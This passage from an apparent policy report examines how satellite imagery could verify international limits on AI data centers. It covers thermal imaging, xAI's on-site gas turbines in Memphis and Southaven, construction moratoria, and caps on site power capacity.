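Unlike an ordinary photograph, which shows only that a chiller exists, a thermal infrared image shows whether it is warm. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to learn when a data center has started up, but a foreign government would need satellites to do this in a closed country, since it could hardly fly drones there.

The British company SatVu sells thermal images from space with unusually fine detail. The European Space Agency (ESA) lists these specifications for its first satellite, HotSat-1:

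- Pixels 3.5 meters wide directly below the satellite, and 6.8 meters wide at a slant of 45 degrees.
- A chance to image the same place every day at 40 degrees latitude if the customer accepts that slant, or every two days at up to 30 degrees.
- Sensitivity to temperature differences of less than 2°C.
- Up to 200 scenes a day, each 4.5 by 3.5 kilometers.

ESA's figures imply that the satellite could cover about 3,150 square kilometers a day. That is more than enough to check a list of known sites, but covering China's 9.6 million square kilometers once would take more than eight years. The pixels are also too large for counting fans, because a 5.5-meter fan would be less than two pixels wide.

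SatVu's thermal coverage has been unreliable. Its HotSat-1 satellite worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *New Announcement of Opportunity offers thermal infrared imaging from HotSat-1* (2024). The next, HotSat-2, was launched on March 30, 2026, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* listing. It has a resolution of 3.5 meters and entered commercial service in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). A third satellite had returned its first images by December 7, according to SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026). SatVu therefore had no working satellite for more than two years, and any agreement that relied on the company would have gone without thermal images during that time.

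SatVu claims much more than it has demonstrated. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, and said it revealed "near-real-time activity". Some chillers, transformers and electrical yards in the image are warm and others are not, which is useful evidence of which parts of the site were running. But SatVu had no working satellite that month, so if one of its own satellites took the image, it was about two years old. The company gave no estimate of the site's power. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises investors monitoring "24/7, regardless of weather", but infrared cameras can't see through thick cloud.

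A more modest example is more convincing. HotSat-2 photographed a Cuban oil refinery on April 25, 2026, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude, according to SatVu's announcement, reproduced in ADS's *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2* (2026). When the satellite entered service, SatVu described its purpose as showing whether an asset is "on or off, hot or not" (SatNow, *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite*). That seems a roughly accurate description of what thermal images can contribute at present.

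Independent research works at a much coarser scale. In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) used data from a NASA instrument, with pixels 500 meters wide, to compare ground temperatures before and after the opening of thousands of data centers outside dense cities. After a data center opened, the ground there was on average about 2°C warmer than in the preceding five years, with increases at individual sites ranging from 0.3 to 9.1°C. They found a rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometers away.

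Waste heat probably doesn't explain all of the temperature rise. Spread over a circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometers (64 square kilometers), 100 megawatts comes to 1.6 watts per square meter, roughly 1% of the sunlight that the ground absorbs on average. New roofs, roads and car parks also warm the ground, and other construction often follows a data center. Marinoni and colleagues did find that the rise coincided with the start of operations, long after builders clear the land, which supports their reading. But whatever the cause, an observer can't use an average over thousands of sites to work out how many megawatts any one of them is using.

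Estimating a data center's power use from thermal images would be difficult even if the images were sharp. A cooling tower releases most of its heat in water vapor and a dry cooler releases it in warm air, so two sites with the same power use could have quite different surface temperatures. Wind and sunshine would also change those temperatures from day to day. An analyst would probably need to calibrate the images against power measurements from sites of the same design, and a closed country would not supply those measurements.

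### Cloud and radar

Cloud blocks both ordinary and thermal photographs. Satellites now pass over often enough that an analyst can usually wait for a clear day, though the Federation of American Scientists still considers cloud a significant barrier in the cloudiest and rainiest regions. Losing a few weeks of images makes little difference when tracking a building that takes two years to construct, but it matters more when trying to identify the week the building began to operate.

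Radar satellites work through cloud and at night because they send out their own microwaves. They should be able to follow the construction of something as large as a data center hall. It is less clear whether they could identify cooling units well enough to estimate power, and the Federation of American Scientists leaves radar to future research. Radar does not measure heat, so it would be a poor substitute for thermal images in telling whether a finished site is running.

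### Capacity and draw

Satellite images are far better evidence of a site's power capacity than of how much power it is using. The number and size of the fans determine how much heat a site can remove, but the amount it is removing depends on how hard the equipment is working, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that analysts cannot determine fan speed. The colored ghosts at Horinger are evidence that the fans were turning, but a data center at 50% of its capacity could easily look the same as one at 90%.

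Cooling capacity limits how much power a data center can use, because the site can't run for long if it produces more heat than it can remove. If analysts have found all the cooling equipment, the site should draw no more than they estimate, within the margin of error. It may draw much less. The four buildings at Horinger have cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power, but with 76% of the racks occupied and the usual average draw of 60 to 80% of capacity, their computers would use only 130 to 174 megawatts.

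A site's maximum power draw may be more useful to an arms-control observer than its actual draw, because a site with idle chips can go to full load without any new construction. But satellites could not check a limit on electricity consumption, or on the total computation a country performs in a year, because both depend on power draw over time. A promise to shut down a particular site completely would be easier to check, since still fans and cold chillers in image after image would be fairly good evidence that the computers are off.

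## Power made on site at xAI's Colossus

An analyst can try to measure the electricity that enters a data center instead of the heat that leaves it. If the site buys all its power from the public grid, the analyst can find its substation and estimate how much power the substation can deliver. This method fails when the site makes some of its own electricity, which is called behind-the-meter generation because the power never passes through the grid's meters. The best-documented case is Colossus, the complex that Elon Musk's AI company xAI began building in Memphis in 2024. SpaceX bought xAI in 2026.

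### The turbines in Memphis

The first data center, Colossus 1, is a converted factory. In July 2024 the local utility marked two substations on a satellite image of the site, an existing one of 8 megawatts and a future one of 150. The Federation of American Scientists found a third in a later image, about the same size as the second, and inferred that it could deliver another 150. This matched the utility's plans, since it was supplying 150 megawatts in May 2025 and expected to add 150 that fall. So an analyst could estimate the grid's contribution quite well from overhead images, at least with one labeled substation for comparison.

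xAI did not wait for the grid. A letter to Musk from the congressman Frank Pallone, Pallone (2026), puts at least 16 gas turbines at the site by June 12, 2024, a week after the project was public. The first chips had power by early September, according to Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, a study by the energy-data firm Cleanview.

Accounts differ on when xAI received permits for its turbines. The Federation of American Scientists says that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. But according to the timeline in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, the county had no permits on file in August 2024, xAI applied for 15 turbines in January 2025, and the county approved them on July 2, 2025. The center represents opponents of the turbines, but De Chant (2025), in *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*, also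 reported the approval the next day. The later date is almost certainly right, which means that xAI ran turbines for about a year without a permit.

Outsiders counted the turbines four times in 2025. Two counts came from flights that the Southern Environmental Law Center arranged in April. Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reported the July count, and the Federation of American Scientists made the last count from a satellite image.

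| Date in 2025 | Method | Turbines |
|---|---|---|
| April 9 | Photographs from an aircraft | 35 on site |
| April 24 | Thermal images from an aircraft | More than 30 running |
| July 1 | Thermal images | 24 on site |
| October 19 | Satellite image | 12 on site |

The second flight was a response to the mayor of Memphis, who had said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center says xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after a threat of legal action on June 17. The removal evidently took some weeks, as 24 turbines were still there on July 1.

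The legal dispute was mostly over the rules rather than the number of turbines. County officials held that "temporary" turbines needed no permit, but the US Environmental Protection Agency stated in January 2026 that they did. A treaty that capped generating capacity would need to specify whether a generator on a trailer counts.

### A power plant across the state line

xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border from the new data center in Memphis. An affiliate bought a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, in July 2025. According to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, the turbines burn gas in Mississippi and send the electricity to Tennessee. The public first learned of them in November 2025, when neighbors complained about the noise.

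xAI acknowledged 27 turbines there in January 2026. According to Taft (2026), in *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit*, emails with the state regulator showed 19 more arriving between late March and early May, for a total of 46. By mid-July the emails showed 59, and the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* with the affiliate, signed at the end of that month, gives 69. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, treats the January figure as an understatement, but it was probably correct when xAI gave it, because 27 plus 19 is 46. The fleet simply grew fast. Thomas notes that the manufacturer GE Vernova says it can install one of its 35-megawatt trailer-mounted turbines in 14 days, so a satellite count could be badly out of date within a month or two.

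Satellite images would have given much the same numbers as the paperwork. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports nearly 60 turbines, with a combined capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, in images of xAI's two sites apparently taken around May 2026. The 46 turbines then at Southaven and the 12 seen in Memphis the previous October add up to 58.

The order of July 2026 set dates for retiring the temporary turbines and let 13 of them run past their original 12-month limit because the permanent ones were late, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. The company told the Memphis Flyer that all 69 would be gone by July 2027, when a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines is to take over. SuperTalk Mississippi reported that the first 11 were out of use. A judge has since refused to dismiss a lawsuit brought by the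 NAACP, a civil rights organization, over the temporary turbines (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). But the state's permit board upheld the permit for the permanent ones in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

The permanent plant would have about a third less capacity than the 1,775 megawatts Gaffney gives for July 2026, although Musk wants to double the data center's IT power. The company will have to keep temporary turbines, build more permanent ones or buy from the grid.

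### What grid supply misses

In the spring of 2025, Colossus 1 could draw 150 megawatts from the grid and, by De Chant's figure, up to 421 megawatts from its 35 turbines. An estimate based on the substations alone would have missed nearly three-quarters of the available power. The same method would miss almost all of the power at Colossus 2, which has the most computing capacity of any site in the world and which Latitude Media described as the only off-grid data center built so far.

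Counting the generators comes much closer. The 1,775 megawatts of generators at Southaven in July are within 6% of the 1,680 megawatts of facility power that Winer gives for Colossus 2 in December. Some of that agreement must be luck, since the figures are five months apart and operators usually install spare generators.

Generators are also easy to spot. The Federation of American Scientists identifies gas turbines by their round exhaust stacks, the square air filters beside them, and their arrangement in neat rows facing the same way. Backup diesel generators are smaller, plain boxes. Large turbines need a pipeline, and an observer can photograph its trench while it is open.

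The turbines' heat reveals more, because a simple gas turbine turns only about a third of the energy in its fuel into electricity and sends most of the rest up the stack at several hundred degrees. Turbines supplying one gigawatt therefore release about two gigawatts of heat, in addition to the gigawatt that leaves through the data center's cooling equipment. The hot stacks should be far easier to see in a thermal image than a lukewarm chiller. At Southaven, drone footage confirmed that more than a dozen of the 27 turbines then on site were running, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. Neither that footage nor the thermal images of Memphis in April, which were taken from an aircraft, proves that a satellite could do the same.

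### The cooling estimate and the stated 300 megawatts

Colossus 1 uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity from this equipment at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts. The Federation considers that range consistent with the published capacity of 300 megawatts.

It is a weak test. The top of the range is two and a half times the bottom, and 300 megawatts is also exactly the amount of grid power that xAI had requested, so the published figure may leave out the turbines. Two rough calculations for late 2025 suggest that the site was larger:

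- Supply: 300 MW from the grid + 12 turbines × 16.5 MW = 498 MW
- Demand: 200,000 chips × 1.3 kW × 1.14 for other computing equipment × 1.4 for cooling and losses = 415 MW

The first estimate assumes that the utility had finished its third substation and that all 12 turbines were the Solar model named in the permit, which Thomas rates at 16.5 megawatts. The second assumes that each chip, including its share of the server, used about as much power as an H100. Either estimate could easily be off by a fifth. But both fall within the range estimated from the cooling equipment, so that range is too wide to show whether the site needed 300 megawatts or nearly 500.

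An analyst who didn't know about the turbines would still have got the same estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts, because the cooling equipment has to remove the heat wherever the electricity comes from.

### Other ways to make power on site

Gas turbines are only one option. Thomas's study covers most of the others:

| Source | Example | What shows from above |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Southaven: 69 units averaging 26 MW | Rows of stacks and air filters, very hot exhaust |
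| Gas engines | Stargate Frontier, Texas (planned): 620 units averaging 4 MW | Long blocks of identical units, hot exhaust |
| Fuel cells | Project Jupiter, New Mexico (planned): up to 2.45 GW | Rows of cabinets, no tall stacks |
| Solar with batteries | Project Jupiter (planned): 500 MW of renewables by 2028 | Very large fields of panels, rows of containers |
| Nuclear | Fermi America, Texas (planned): four reactors, 4.5 GW | Years of construction, reactor buildings, large cooling systems |

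Engines are small, so a big site needs hundreds of them, and analysts can count them as they arrive. In May 2026 Thomas could see 18 of the 32 engines planned for one site in Ohio. A later update, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026), includes a satellite image of a finished engine plant in Utah. The plant is among the largest of its kind in the country, but it had started up with almost no press coverage.

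Fuel cells are probably the hardest power source to assess remotely. They make electricity from gas without burning it, and Thomas estimates that they emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines. The developers of Project Jupiter switched to fuel cells partly because local people objected to the original plan for turbines and diesel generators. A government could make the same switch to reduce the emissions that satellites can detect, though it would still need a gas supply.

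Solar power is very easy to see from above because it takes so much land. Panels produce perhaps a quarter of their rated output on average, so a steady gigawatt takes about four gigawatts of panels, or about 100 square kilometers at 2.5 hectares per megawatt. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) cites land use as one reason renewables have played an extremely limited role at data centers. Batteries need less space but don't generate power. At Colossus they mostly smooth out sudden changes in the chips' demand, so adding their capacity to the turbines' would count the same power twice.

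### Measuring the exhaust

Observers can also use satellites to look for a plant's emissions. Climate TRACE's *Going the Distance with Remote Sensing* (2023) explains how the coalition, which estimates greenhouse gas emissions from individual sources around the world, combines satellite images with ground data and machine learning. For power plants, the models learn what a running plant looks like from sites with published output. A common sign is white vapor above a cooling tower or a wet chimney filter. The models use these signs to estimate how much electricity the plant made, and then use that figure to estimate its emissions. An arms-control observer watching a data center would want the electricity estimate rather than the emissions.

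The method is poorly suited to Southaven. Simple gas turbines have no cooling towers and seldom produce a visible plume. Climate TRACE says the two Sentinel-2 satellites pass over every five days, which makes 73 images a year before losses to cloud, each showing a single moment. In a national total, overestimates for some plants partly cancel underestimates for others, but nothing offsets the error in an estimate for a single plant.

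Nitrogen dioxide is easier to detect from space than carbon dioxide because the air normally contains much less of it. The Southern Environmental Law Center's timeline mentions a study that used NASA data and found 3% more nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived in Memphis, with peaks in late 2024. The increase fits the arrival of the turbines, but weather and traffic can easily change the level by more than 3%, and nobody could have worked out the number of turbines from the increase. The July 2025 permit required emission controls, so a later fall in nitrogen dioxide could mean cleaner turbines, fewer turbines or both.

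Even a perfect measurement of carbon dioxide would leave wide uncertainty about how much power a site generates. Fortune (2026) reported that when Bloomberg estimated the emissions of planned on-site gas plants, it had to assume that they would run at 60% to 100% of capacity and burn gas at the rate of a typical simple turbine. An observer working back from emissions to power would also need to know the plant's efficiency, because plants that make extra electricity from their exhaust heat get roughly 50% more electricity from the same gas.

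### How common on-site power is becoming

In June 2026 Thomas counted 59 American data centers, totaling about 90 gigawatts, that planned to generate their own power. That was more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity. The figure covers data centers of every kind, but AI accounts for most of the very large ones. Only about 2 gigawatts were running, and three-quarters of that was xAI's. By October the plans had passed 100 gigawatts and the running capacity had nearly doubled.

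Many of these plants will never be built. BloombergNEF tracks 124 gigawatts of announced on-site gas and has found a target date for only 56% of it. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that on-site generation will power well over half of new American data centers from 2028, whereas Latitude Media reports that BloombergNEF expects most data centers to have grid connections. Both could be right, since many developers plan to start on their own generators and connect to the grid later.

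Almost 90% of the on-site gas power projects that BloombergNEF had found by March were in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). So under an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese analysts would probably learn more from counting generators than American analysts would.

### When to count generators

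Generators are better evidence than cooling equipment at a site with no grid connection, particularly if the cooling equipment is hard to see, as it is at Amazon's standard buildings. With a good enough thermal camera, they are also better evidence of whether a site is running. Counting generators is less useful once the site connects to the grid, because the turbines may then be the main supply, a supplement or a backup, and they look the same in all three roles.

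Cooling equipment also has the advantage of standing next to the chips it serves, whereas one power plant can supply several data centers. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Musk has announced two more data centers at Southaven. Once they are running, the turbines there will no longer indicate the size of any one data center. For most sites, an analyst should therefore start with the cooling equipment and use the generators as a check. A large mismatch would also be informative. An analyst who found well over a gigawatt of cooling at Colossus 2, and no grid supply to match, would have had good reason to follow the power lines into Mississippi.

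## A moratorium on new large data centers

A construction freeze would bar parties to an agreement from starting to build any data center above a certain size after a certain date. Of all the possible AI limits, this one is closest to the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. It would also be easier to verify by satellite than a cap on power, because an analyst could compare a new image with one from the day of signing to see whether a building had gone up, instead of estimating power use from cooling fans.

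### From cleared land to running chips

The Federation of American Scientists lists the steps of construction that an analyst can follow from above. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Clearing. Bare earth replaces fields or trees.
2. Foundations. The outline of the building appears, and with it the floor area.
3. Steel frame.
4. Roof and outer walls. After this nobody can see inside.
5. Cooling units, backup generators and substation.
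6. Commissioning. Crews test the site and switch it on, and very little changes outside.

Until the fifth step, the building could easily be mistaken for a warehouse. An analyst may guess earlier if it stands next to a power station or matches a design the company has used before, but a guess is a poor basis for accusing another government. The Federation notes that even at the fifth step, the substation may be indoors in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, leaving only the cooling units and generators visible from above.

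A typical data center takes 18 to 30 months from "concept to commissioning", according to the Federation. Satellites cannot observe design and permitting, so the visible part is shorter, and it can be much shorter. The first part of Colossus 2 was ready within eight months of land clearing. The last steps can also be quick. At Horinger, one building went from crane to operation in ten weeks at most.

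### The Ajman site, image by image

The Federation followed one site through most of these steps. Khazna's data center in Ajman is to have 20 halls of 5 megawatts each and a footprint of 100,000 square meters, which is about 1,000 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image.

| Date | What the image shows | What Khazna said |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, near a power station | Nothing yet about this location |
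| October 14, 2024 | The outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground | October 15: work has begun, and the site will be running by the third quarter of 2025 |
| November 16, 2024 | The dark line is the start of a paved road | |
| April 3, 2025 | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east | April 21: the steel structures are complete, and the first phase will be finished in December 2026 |
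| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark base layer | |
| August 22, 2025 | Metal framework close to complete, with some foundation still exposed at the eastern end | |
| November 13, 2025 | Much progress on the roof | |

Khazna made its statement about the steel 18 days after the April image was taken, so that image alone doesn't disprove it. But the framework was still unfinished in the August image, which does disprove the statement, at least if "steel structures" has its ordinary meaning.

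Khazna had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress, whereas a government breaking a freeze would want to hide its construction. The images would be equally useful against either deception. But Khazna's announcement of the project helped analysts know where to look, and a cheating government would make no such announcement.

Measured against the revised date of December 2026, the images gave this much warning:

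- from the disturbed ground in October 2024: 26 months
- from the nearly finished framework in August 2025: 16 months
- from the roof in November 2025: 13 months

If Khazna had kept to its original schedule, the first figure would have been 9 to 11 months. All of these figures are warning times for a large building. The Federation describes no cooling units or generators in any of the images, so an analyst who had missed the announcement would have known in November 2025 only that someone was roofing a very large hall near a power station. That would justify asking the other government about the building, but it wouldn't prove a violation.

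### Moratoria in the United States

American politicians and voters drafted a large number of construction freezes in 2026, nearly all of them for reasons unrelated to AI capability.

The main exception is a bill in Congress that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March. Sanders's office called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the "construction or upgrading" of AI data centers until Congress passes laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, protect communities from higher bills and pollution, and expressly end the moratorium. The Department of Energy could inspect sites and issue subpoenas.

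In March, the Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to advance in either house, according to its report *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), carried by WRTV. The House version had nine co-sponsors in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

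The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. This would put pressure on other governments, but it is not a treaty, and a country with such laws could still import the hardware even if it didn't follow them. The bill quotes the heads of two AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as saying in 2026 that they would favor a pause or a slowdown if other countries joined in.

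New York was the first state to impose a freeze. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that stops state environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more. The order covers expansions as well as new sites but does not affect local permits, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. It exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. In a treaty, an exemption for research could make the whole rule ineffective. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline and runs until the state finishes an environmental study.

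The New York legislature had already passed a stricter bill on June 4, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The bill had not yet reached the governor on December 2, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (2026).

Most other states have gone no further than proposals. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) counted 14 states that had considered a moratorium by June, with thresholds from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it.

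Local governments have done more. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). On November 3, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The results included five full bans and twelve partial ones (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). Four of the partial bans, all in Ohio, apply above 25 megawatts (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

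Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that several cities adopted or extended moratoriums around the same time. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" although nobody had applied to build one. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027. In Memphis, where SpaceX has both Colossus sites, the council split 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium and then passed a 135-day moratorium 7–5.

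Supporters of local moratoriums raise much the same concerns everywhere: electricity, water, land and noise. None of these depends on how much computation the chips perform. A developer could meet most of the complaints with quieter fans, a cooling system that uses little water, and a power supply that doesn't raise anyone's bills, without making the site less useful for training AI. A developer can also build in another county. The local measures therefore have little direct effect on AI capability, though they show that a freeze on construction can win votes.

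### Where a treaty could draw its lines

A treaty without inspectors would have to define the data centers it covers differently from a domestic law, which can rely on paperwork and inspectors. Sanders's bill, for example, covers a site above 20 megawatts if it can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cools its chips with liquid. A satellite could not check either the rack capacity or the cooling method.

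The size threshold is the most difficult of these. The Federation of American Scientists considers its visual signs suited to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller data centers may be in ordinary commercial buildings. Most of the American thresholds are 50 megawatts or lower. With the usual error of a factor of 1.4, a site of exactly 50 megawatts could be estimated at anywhere from 36 to 70 megawatts. Yet 50 megawatts of IT power is still enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month with the chips used at Colossus 2.

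A threshold also needs a rule for adding buildings together. Sanders's bill combines "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" under common control, but establishing control requires company records. While Epoch AI was looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park, it also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers there. In a closed country, an analyst might not know which buildings were under common control. Treating all data centers within a set distance as one site, whoever owns them, would solve this, but it would sometimes penalize companies just for being neighbors.

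Maine's governor, Janet Mills, said she would have signed the state's moratorium if it had exempted a project already under way at a former mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government. New York's order exempts projects whose permit applications were complete when it took effect. A better rule for satellite verification would let a country finish any building whose foundations appear in images from the cutoff date. Because archives of images already exist, negotiators could choose a past date to avoid a rush to pour foundations during the talks. Analysts can also see whether work has stopped, as in Epoch AI's image of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where construction of the second phase paused in January 2025.

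Extensions that add a new hall are easy to check because the hall looks like any other new building. More equipment beside an existing hall is harder to judge. Sharp images would reveal an extra row of cooling units, but the units could be replacements or spares. The Federation also notes that building work often continues at a site that is already running, so activity alone is weak evidence of an extension.

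Conversions give less warning, because they skip the first four steps. The converted factory that houses Colossus 1 had its first chips running about three months after the project became public. Under a freeze that covered only data centers, a government could legally build large empty "warehouses" and fit out several of them at once when it decided to leave the agreement. An observer would then have about three months of warning instead of a year or two. A treaty could make this harder by restricting the equipment instead of the building, for instance by banning new outdoor cooling above a certain number of fans at any site with a large power supply. Like the ABM Treaty's rule on radars, this limit could be checked with photographs, although it would probably also rule out some factories.

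Nobody could reliably check new chips in old halls from above, unless the owner also had to change the cooling. The gain can be large. An H100 with its share of other equipment uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts of IT power, so:

- a hall full of H100s has about 675 per megawatt
- a hall with the chips used at Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt
- replacing the first with the second adds 75% to the computing capacity with no more power

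Some owners could add computing capacity without replacing anything. If about a quarter of the racks at Horinger are empty, as the figures for the area suggest, filling them would add a third to the site's capacity without any construction. Sanders's bill deals with both cases by banning upgrades, but it can do so only because American officials could go inside the data centers.

### Who would gain from a freeze

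The best argument for a freeze is that it turns a difficult measurement into a yes-or-no question. An error of 40% matters a great deal when checking a limit in megawatts, but hardly at all when checking whether a new building has appeared in a field. A government that wants to keep its promise not to build new large data centers can also prove it easily by not building any. The idea is unusually popular for an arms-control measure. Trapnell cites a poll from October 2026 in which 71% of people in Ohio favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

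One objection to a freeze is that it would preserve any lead that exists when it begins. The largest known AI data centers are all American and far larger than China's Horinger site, so China would be agreeing to stay behind. If countries could finish the buildings they had started, the American lead might grow, because the largest known planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, is also American.

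China might still prefer a freeze to an open race. If the record for computing capacity at one site kept doubling every seven months, it would be about eleven times higher in two years, and the United States would give up that growth. Whether a freeze would benefit China depends on how fast it expects to build without one, and Chinese and American officials could easily disagree about that. Both sides accepted the 1972 freeze partly because each was ahead in something. It's harder to see what China's advantage would be here, unless the agreement also covered chip exports.

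Refitting existing data centers with better chips seems to merit more weight than the question of who is ahead, because it would weaken the freeze even if everyone complied. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works and $26 billion is for servers and networks. A freeze would stop only the first, smaller kind of spending. Chip factories would keep producing better chips every year, and owners with no new buildings to put them in would have good reason to replace their old ones. The computing capacity of the world's AI data centers would therefore keep growing long after their power capacity stopped growing.

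## A cap on site power and a ban on gigawatt-scale clusters

A cap on site power would let a country keep building data centers as long as none drew more than a set amount of power. A ban on gigawatt-scale clusters is the same kind of limit with a high threshold. Both limit the computing at each site rather than a country's total, so a country could obey a 1-gigawatt cap and still have fifty sites of 900 megawatts each. A treaty with either limit would have to define the boundaries of a site.

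### Sites, campuses and clusters

A site is a group of data center buildings in one location. A campus is one site, or several neighboring sites, with a single owner. A cluster is a set of chips linked by a fast network so they can work on the same task.

A satellite image shows where a site ends, because the halls, fences and cooling units stop there. It usually shows the outline of a campus too, since owners tend to repeat one building design, but the owner's name has to come from another source. Satellite images cannot show the extent of a cluster, which depends on which cables connect which racks and on how the operator assigns work to them. The operator can change that assignment without moving any equipment.

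A cluster may be much smaller than its site because, as Epoch AI points out, operators can run many jobs there side by side or divide the site among customers. A cluster may also span several sites. According to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, Microsoft will connect its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated optical fiber and run them as one supercomputer. The Atlanta site has 636 megawatts of IT power. The first part of the Wisconsin site has about 450,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about 370 megawatts at Atlanta's ratio of power to H100-equivalents. Together they would make a cluster of about a gigawatt, though neither site is close to that size.

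A literal ban on gigawatt clusters would therefore prohibit something satellites cannot observe. To work without inspectors, it would have to ban gigawatt sites instead.

### Neighbors in Ohio and Texas

The boundary of a site is open to argument when several campuses are close together. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes Google's multi-campus clusters around Omaha and Columbus as the top two AI sites. It cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's Columbus sites exceed 1 gigawatt, of which about 500 megawatts is for AI. Epoch AI lists "Google Columbus" and "Google New Albany" as separate data centers, and neither is among its five largest. So whether Google has a gigawatt site in Ohio depends on whether its campuses there are counted together. A boundary based on distance alone would also include Meta's New Albany site, which is across the street from Google's.

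Abilene, Texas, raises the same problem with different owners. Epoch AI lists Stargate Abilene, which houses Oracle's chips, separately from an expansion by the developer Crusoe, which is for Microsoft's chips. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the expansion would reach 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027. At Stargate Abilene's current ratio of power to computing capacity, that would take about 1,200 megawatts. With Oracle's current 824 megawatts, the two together would total about 2 gigawatts. Counting by owner would split the complex into one site above a gigawatt and one below.

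An observer could not tell from either boundary whether fiber joins neighboring data centers into one cluster. A photograph might show the trench for a new cable while it is open, but every data center has fiber connections, and the trench would not reveal whether the chips at both ends were training the same model.

As with a construction freeze, a treaty could avoid some of this by ignoring who owns each site. Its parties would be states, so the United States would be responsible for everything in New Albany, whichever company built it. The rule might be that no circle 10 kilometers across may contain more than a gigawatt of data center capacity. Each government would then decide which companies get to use the allowance. A fixed circle works better than adding up all sites within 10 kilometers of one another, because that method could count a chain of neighboring sites across a whole region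 as one cluster. New Albany would probably be over the limit from the start, though, partly because of ordinary cloud computing that has little to do with AI.

### Why the cap should be on capacity

A cap could apply to a site's power capacity, its power draw, its computing capacity or its purpose. Of these, satellites can estimate only power capacity reasonably well.

Images show little about how much power a site draws, though they sometimes reveal idle equipment. In December 2025, some chillers at Alibaba's Zhangbei site in northern China seemed to have snow in their fan openings, according to Epoch AI data republished by Globaia (2026). Epoch AI inferred that the chillers were off, since warm air would have melted the snow. But the operator could turn them back on at any time.

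Zhangbei also shows why computing capacity would be a poor legal unit. Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in June but only about 32,000 in September, although the latest observation behind both estimates was from January. The most likely explanation is that Epoch changed its assumption about the chips inside, since its September data are based on Nvidia's H20, a much slower processor than the H100. A government could hardly accuse another of a violation based on an estimate that can fall by three-quarters without any new observation of the site.

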